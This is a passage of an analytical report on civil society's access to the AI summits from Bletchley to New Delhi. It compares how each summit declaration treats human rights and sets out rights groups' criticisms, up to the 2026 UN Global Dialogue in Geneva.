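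These problems were foreseeable. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, a call to the organisers before the summit, had warned that limited funding and opaque selection weakened civil society's participation. On 5 February, five days before the opening, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) wrote that nobody yet knew which organisations would be invited or on what terms. Late invitations are an inconvenience for a group in Brussels, but they can prevent someone who needs a visa from attending, since a visa normally takes about two weeks.

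TEDIC, whose director travelled from Paraguay to attend, confirmed part of this account. It found the African Union well represented but Latin America largely absent, and reported that the few panels on human rights were low-profile and dominated by large technology companies.

The French figures don't refute the groups' complaints about access to the summit, because they mostly measure consultation beforehand. The figure of a thousand guests combines business and civil society, so it doesn't show the balance between them. According to the press kit, the organisers chose these guests "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". That is an odd criterion for an open debate, since it could favour people who already agreed with the hosts. Amnesty's account of the visa problems is specific and plausible, but it doesn't give the number of people affected.

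### What an invitation gained

There is no public evidence that the civil society groups who attended changed the text of any of the declarations. At Bletchley the timing made it unlikely. Governments had signed the declaration by the end of the first day, the same day that the invited groups published their communique, so officials had presumably settled the wording before the groups arrived. The groups' contributions went into the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which Britain published as chair of the summit and not as government policy. The summaries commit no government to anything. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who signed the communique, reported from one roundtable that tests of AI models should include "societal metrics" and reflect how the models are used in the real world, which was much the same as what the communique had asked for.

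One change in wording followed outside pressure. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* noted that the Bletchley Declaration only recognised the importance of inclusive action, whereas the Seoul Declaration committed governments to "actively" including a wide range of stakeholders. The open letter may have contributed, though South Korea had its own reasons for making inclusivity a theme. The leaders made this commitment at a summit that had just nine entries for academia and civil society.

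Paris is the best test because many groups took part in the preparations. TEDIC reported criticism that governments had drafted the final statement without first consulting civil society or academia. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the working groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. They describe a "participation paradox" across the summits: organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. Their organisations campaign for a larger role for civil society, so they are not neutral, but their judgement fits the record.

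Participation may have affected projects more than declarations. More than 200 people joined the contact group on AI in the public interest, and the French organisers say they consulted hundreds of civil society organisations about a new international platform for such AI. Access Now welcomed the resulting initiative, Current AI, and its emphasis on the voice of civil society. It is hard to know how much the groups shaped Current AI. They may also have had some unseen influence on the declarations, which governments negotiate in private.

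Data Privacy Brasil warned that being invited also carries a risk of "instrumentalisation", in which organisers use the presence of civil society to make a process look more open than it is. This may be why groups now ask for more than an invitation. At a May 2026 workshop on the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, participants wanted travel funding and help with visas, as Amnesty had in Paris. They also asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and for the hosts to disclose how contributions affect decisions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Swiss officials at the workshop said the summit's format and scope were still open.

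## What the declarations say about human rights and what the groups found missing

The groups' last objection was to the summit texts. Governments mentioned human rights in every text from Bletchley to Paris but left them out in New Delhi. A text can refer to human rights as a value, refer to human rights law as binding, or set a specific duty. The groups wanted specific duties, but none of the summit texts includes any.

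### The clauses compared

The clauses on human rights are in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the two Seoul texts, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). A Seoul clause on remedy is also relevant, although it does not mention human rights by name.

| Text | What governments wrote | Strength |
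|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, opening | Welcomed international work on AI that aims, among other things, to protect human rights | Value only |
| Bletchley, on opportunities | Wanted AI to help people enjoy their human rights | Value only |
| Bletchley, on risks | Recognised that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed" | Value only, though governments called the matter urgent |
| Seoul leaders, paragraph 5 | Called for more cooperation on AI, partly to protect and promote human rights | Value only |
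| Seoul ministers, 1.1 | Encouraged "all relevant actors" to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts | Describes a duty but only encourages it |
| Seoul ministers, 1.3 | Affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations" | Names the law as binding |
| Seoul ministers, 3.1 | Recognised that AI could help to protect human rights | Value only |
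| Paris, paragraph 2 | Described an approach that will enable AI to be "human rights based" | Value only |
| Paris, paragraph 4 | Underlined the need for "a global reflection" on many subjects, including respect for human rights law | Names the law, but as a topic for discussion |
| New Delhi | Did not mention rights | None |

Amnesty's assessment of Bletchley was accurate. In PoliticsHome, Nolan and Maryam welcomed the references to the protection and enjoyment of rights, but feared they were "mere lip service" because governments had not mentioned their obligations under existing human rights law. They also objected that the plans for testing AI relied on technical evaluations and did not measure its effects on human rights. The declaration acknowledges that AI is already used in housing, employment, health and justice and poses significant risks there, but the joint agenda at the end covers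 only frontier AI.

Six months later, the ministers in Seoul did mention states' obligations under human rights law. The reference is limited because it comes in a paragraph about frontier models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it follows two weapons conventions and a Security Council resolution. The sentence could be read to cover police cameras, but the ministers gave no sign that they meant it to. The phrase "in accordance with each state's obligations" also means a government has to respect only the treaties it has joined. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the statement without being parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting privacy and free expression.

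The clause on remedy is closer to what the groups wanted. Its four verbs resemble the steps of human rights due diligence, and no other summit text mentions remedy. But the ministers did not describe the adverse impacts as impacts on people's rights, and they only encouraged companies to act, without requiring it. The same statement, reproduced by the Australian Government, praises AI's "transformative benefits" for public administration and welfare without mentioning wrongful decisions. The Netherlands agreed to the statement three years after its cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

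The Paris statement mentions human rights law, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, but leaves out several specific concerns that governments listed in 2023.

| Named in the text | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights (number of mentions) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Human rights law | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
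| Accountability | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Human oversight | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bias or discrimination | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The Seoul text no longer mentioned bias, and the Paris text also dropped privacy, accountability and human oversight. Human rights law already covers privacy and discrimination, but naming them would have made the Paris text more useful, because disputes about facial recognition and benefits algorithms are largely about these two rights. The Paris text did add gender equality, consumer protection and the effects of AI on work and the environment. Like the earlier texts, it covers only civil uses.

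### The verdicts on Paris

Access Now said the statement "had the right intentions but was devoid of tangible action", and blamed geopolitics. It said the summit as a whole had left no meaningful space to discuss how to anchor safeguards in international human rights law. ARTICLE 19 called the declaration's language on human rights and humanitarian law "weak and generic". It also criticised the summit for concentrating on private companies' use of AI and neglecting its use by public bodies in welfare, migration and law enforcement. That criticism also applies to the declaration, which mentions none of those three areas.

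In its newsletter, EDRi (2025) said that the EU's leaders had given in to the United States, the technology industry and some member states, "sacrificing human rights and environmental protections" for innovation. It did not discuss the wording of the statement. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) discussed the wording in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. RSF welcomed governments' promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a concept missing from the Seoul Declaration, but found no practical steps to regulate the industry. It called for AI developers to be liable for harm to people's right to reliable information, and for criminal penalties for publishing deepfakes intended to manipulate.

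These complaints describe the text fairly. Governments wrote that they "underline the need for a global reflection" integrating respect for human rights law, which commits them to little more than further discussion. A state could buy an unlawful surveillance system without contradicting that wording.

### Access Now's comparison with the United Nations

Access Now also said that the summit fell below the standards the UN General Assembly had already agreed. It said that UN resolutions had applied human rights and humanitarian law to the whole life of an AI system, and that they "prohibit" systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

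The main resolution on the subject is *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to Mishra (2024) in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. In paragraph 5, the Assembly emphasised that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It called on states, and on others where applicable, to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

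The Assembly asked states to stop, but resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so "prohibit" is too strong a word. The Assembly also did not name any system that fails the test, so a government can support the resolution and still say its own cameras pass. The resolution's definition of AI systems excludes military ones, so Access Now must have had another resolution in mind when it mentioned humanitarian law.

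The comparison is accurate. The Paris statement contains no call for governments to stop using any AI system. The UN General Assembly also encouraged states to give people notice and an explanation of automated decisions, and to promote human oversight through measures such as human review or effective redress. It called for impact assessments to protect human rights and for work against algorithmic discrimination. Phrases such as "where appropriate" soften many of these points, but they are still far more specific than the Paris text, in which governments only acknowledged the UN resolutions in a list of existing initiatives. The leaders in Seoul had gone slightly further by welcoming the 2024 resolution by name, but their summary of it mentioned safeguards and using AI "for good" and left out human rights. Repeating paragraph 5 in Paris would have required little of governments, since almost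 all the endorsing states belong to the Assembly that had adopted it eleven months earlier.

### Why a stronger text disappointed more

The Paris text improved on Bletchley's in its references to human rights law, but ARTICLE 19, the one large group that compared the two directly, preferred Bletchley's treatment of risk. It recalled that governments at Bletchley had warned of "significant risks" and the urgency of addressing them, whereas the leaders in Paris had presented an almost entirely positive picture. The Paris text supports this criticism, as it uses the word "risks" only once, in the promise about information integrity.

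The groups also judged what governments did around the text. ARTICLE 19 cited 109 billion euros of private AI investment announced by President Macron and a European Commission initiative to mobilise another 200 billion. The Commission had just dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, a decision RSF called a "deeply regrettable signal". Loosening rules that would enforce human rights makes governments' endorsement of those rights less reassuring.

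Expectations had also risen. The UN resolution, the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act were all adopted between the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Paris summit in February 2025, so a statement that had looked like a first step at Bletchley now looked like a retreat. France had also promised a summit about AI in the public interest. Before it opened, the American digital rights organisation EFF complained that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability, and that the organisers had not explained how the public interest connected with human rights guarantees or what steps this would require. The final statement did not explain either point.

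### Support for the statement, and two refusals

Some civil society organisations found the text good enough to endorse. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had also been at Bletchley, is on Digital Watch's list of non-state supporters, along with the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Partnership on AI. Endorsing the text had no downside for them and may have been a way to encourage further work, but it shows that the rights movement was not unanimous.

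Others welcomed the summit's funding but criticised its statements. Access Now and the directors of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised Current AI, the new public interest fund. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, nevertheless thought the summit had missed its chance to offer an alternative to ever larger AI models. Funding systems that respect rights also does not stop a police force from using one that doesn't.

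The United States and the United Kingdom are missing from the list of endorsing countries published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Müller and Spielkamp reported with some dismay that he also liked the event's "deregulatory flavor". Neither explanation mentions human rights. The British government and the groups both found the text vague, but the groups wanted tighter limits on security agencies, while the government wanted more attention to threats. The American refusal is a sharper change, since Washington had led the more demanding UN resolution under the previous administration.

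### New Delhi

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a global majority country. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend their rights, welcomed the summit's attention to development and access to computing power in *Trust in What We See* (2026), but called a development framing without a human rights framework "incomplete".

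The final declaration has no such framework. It does not contain the words "rights", "risk", "harm" or "safety". It covers access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It uses "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe new platforms and guidelines that the governments "take note of" or "recognize". In the section on secure and trusted AI, they recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures and of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

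In Paris, governments no longer wrote about catastrophic risk but still mentioned human rights three times. In New Delhi, they mentioned neither, which is further evidence that writing less about catastrophic risk does not by itself lead governments to write more about human rights.

More governments endorsed this text than any earlier summit declaration. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations when the declaration came out on the Saturday evening, a day later than expected. The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Myanmar, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which did not sign in Paris. This does not show that the rights wording kept those two out in Paris, because much else changed between the texts.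 But so many governments with such different records were unlikely to endorse a declaration that required much of any of them on human rights.

Attendance was far more open than at earlier summits. Members of the public could visit, and Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* (2026) reported more than 500,000 visitors. Civil society groups ran sessions on the official programme and events outside it. But Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not let civil society in on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. They also criticised the declaration for failing to address human rights or provide a way to track whether governments keep their voluntary commitments.

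Amnesty International was the harshest critic, saying that the summits had "time and again proven largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. It asked states for clear prohibitions. It based its criticism of the host, India, on its own research into facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated system in the state of Telangana that had shut thousands of people out of support with food, income and housing. Amnesty also objected to the summit's emphasis on sovereignty, which it thought encouraged a race for power and growth.

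Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation that attended the summit, was more positive in *AI Impact Summit* (2026). It too complained that human rights were missing and that language about innovation and trust obscured questions of due diligence and reparation. But it valued the references to national sovereignty and to international processes already under way, because they left room for countries to make their own rules and for the UN to continue its work. The reading about the UN is optimistic, as governments referred only to "existing international and other initiatives" and did not name the UN. Governments also often invoke sovereignty to reject criticism of their human rights records.

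Access Now took part in the New Delhi summit but seems not to have published a verdict on the declaration. On the evening of 19 February, it co-hosted a discussion away from the venue about what was "being left unsaid in official rooms", in the words of the invitation (Access Now, 2026). It also helped to organise an official session on AI and cybersecurity the next day. Human Rights Watch and ARTICLE 19 appear to have issued no statement on the declaration, and it is unclear whether EDRi or RSF responded.

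### The UN dialogue and the Geneva summit

The United Nations opened its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Governments had agreed to it in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact and repeated the commitment in the Paris statement. One session was on respecting, protecting and promoting human rights, and the organisers invited Access Now to speak.

In Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026), its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena asked for binding legal standards on digital surveillance technologies and AI. He also called for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian and human rights law, especially in war, a subject the summit declarations had excluded. Five months after a summit largely about access to AI, he argued that people around the world need "agency" even more than access.

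On the same day, India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the dialogue that AI governance must uphold human rights and preserve human oversight, according to *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). His government had just hosted a summit whose declaration mentions neither. The published documents do not show whether India gives these subjects less weight in a negotiated text than in a speech, or whether other governments would not agree to include them.

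In October 2026, 80 organisations and individuals endorsed an open letter about the UN dialogue and the 2027 summit in Geneva. According to APC's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, the signatories want governments to base both international cooperation and their own AI rules on human rights law. They welcomed the growing concern about AI's risks, including among AI companies' own staff, but said it should reinforce attention to harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years. They want the UN to build agreement on a basic set of issues grounded in human rights law, and the summits to raise money and hold governments and companies to their existing commitments. They did not ask for a comprehensive treaty or a single global regulator.
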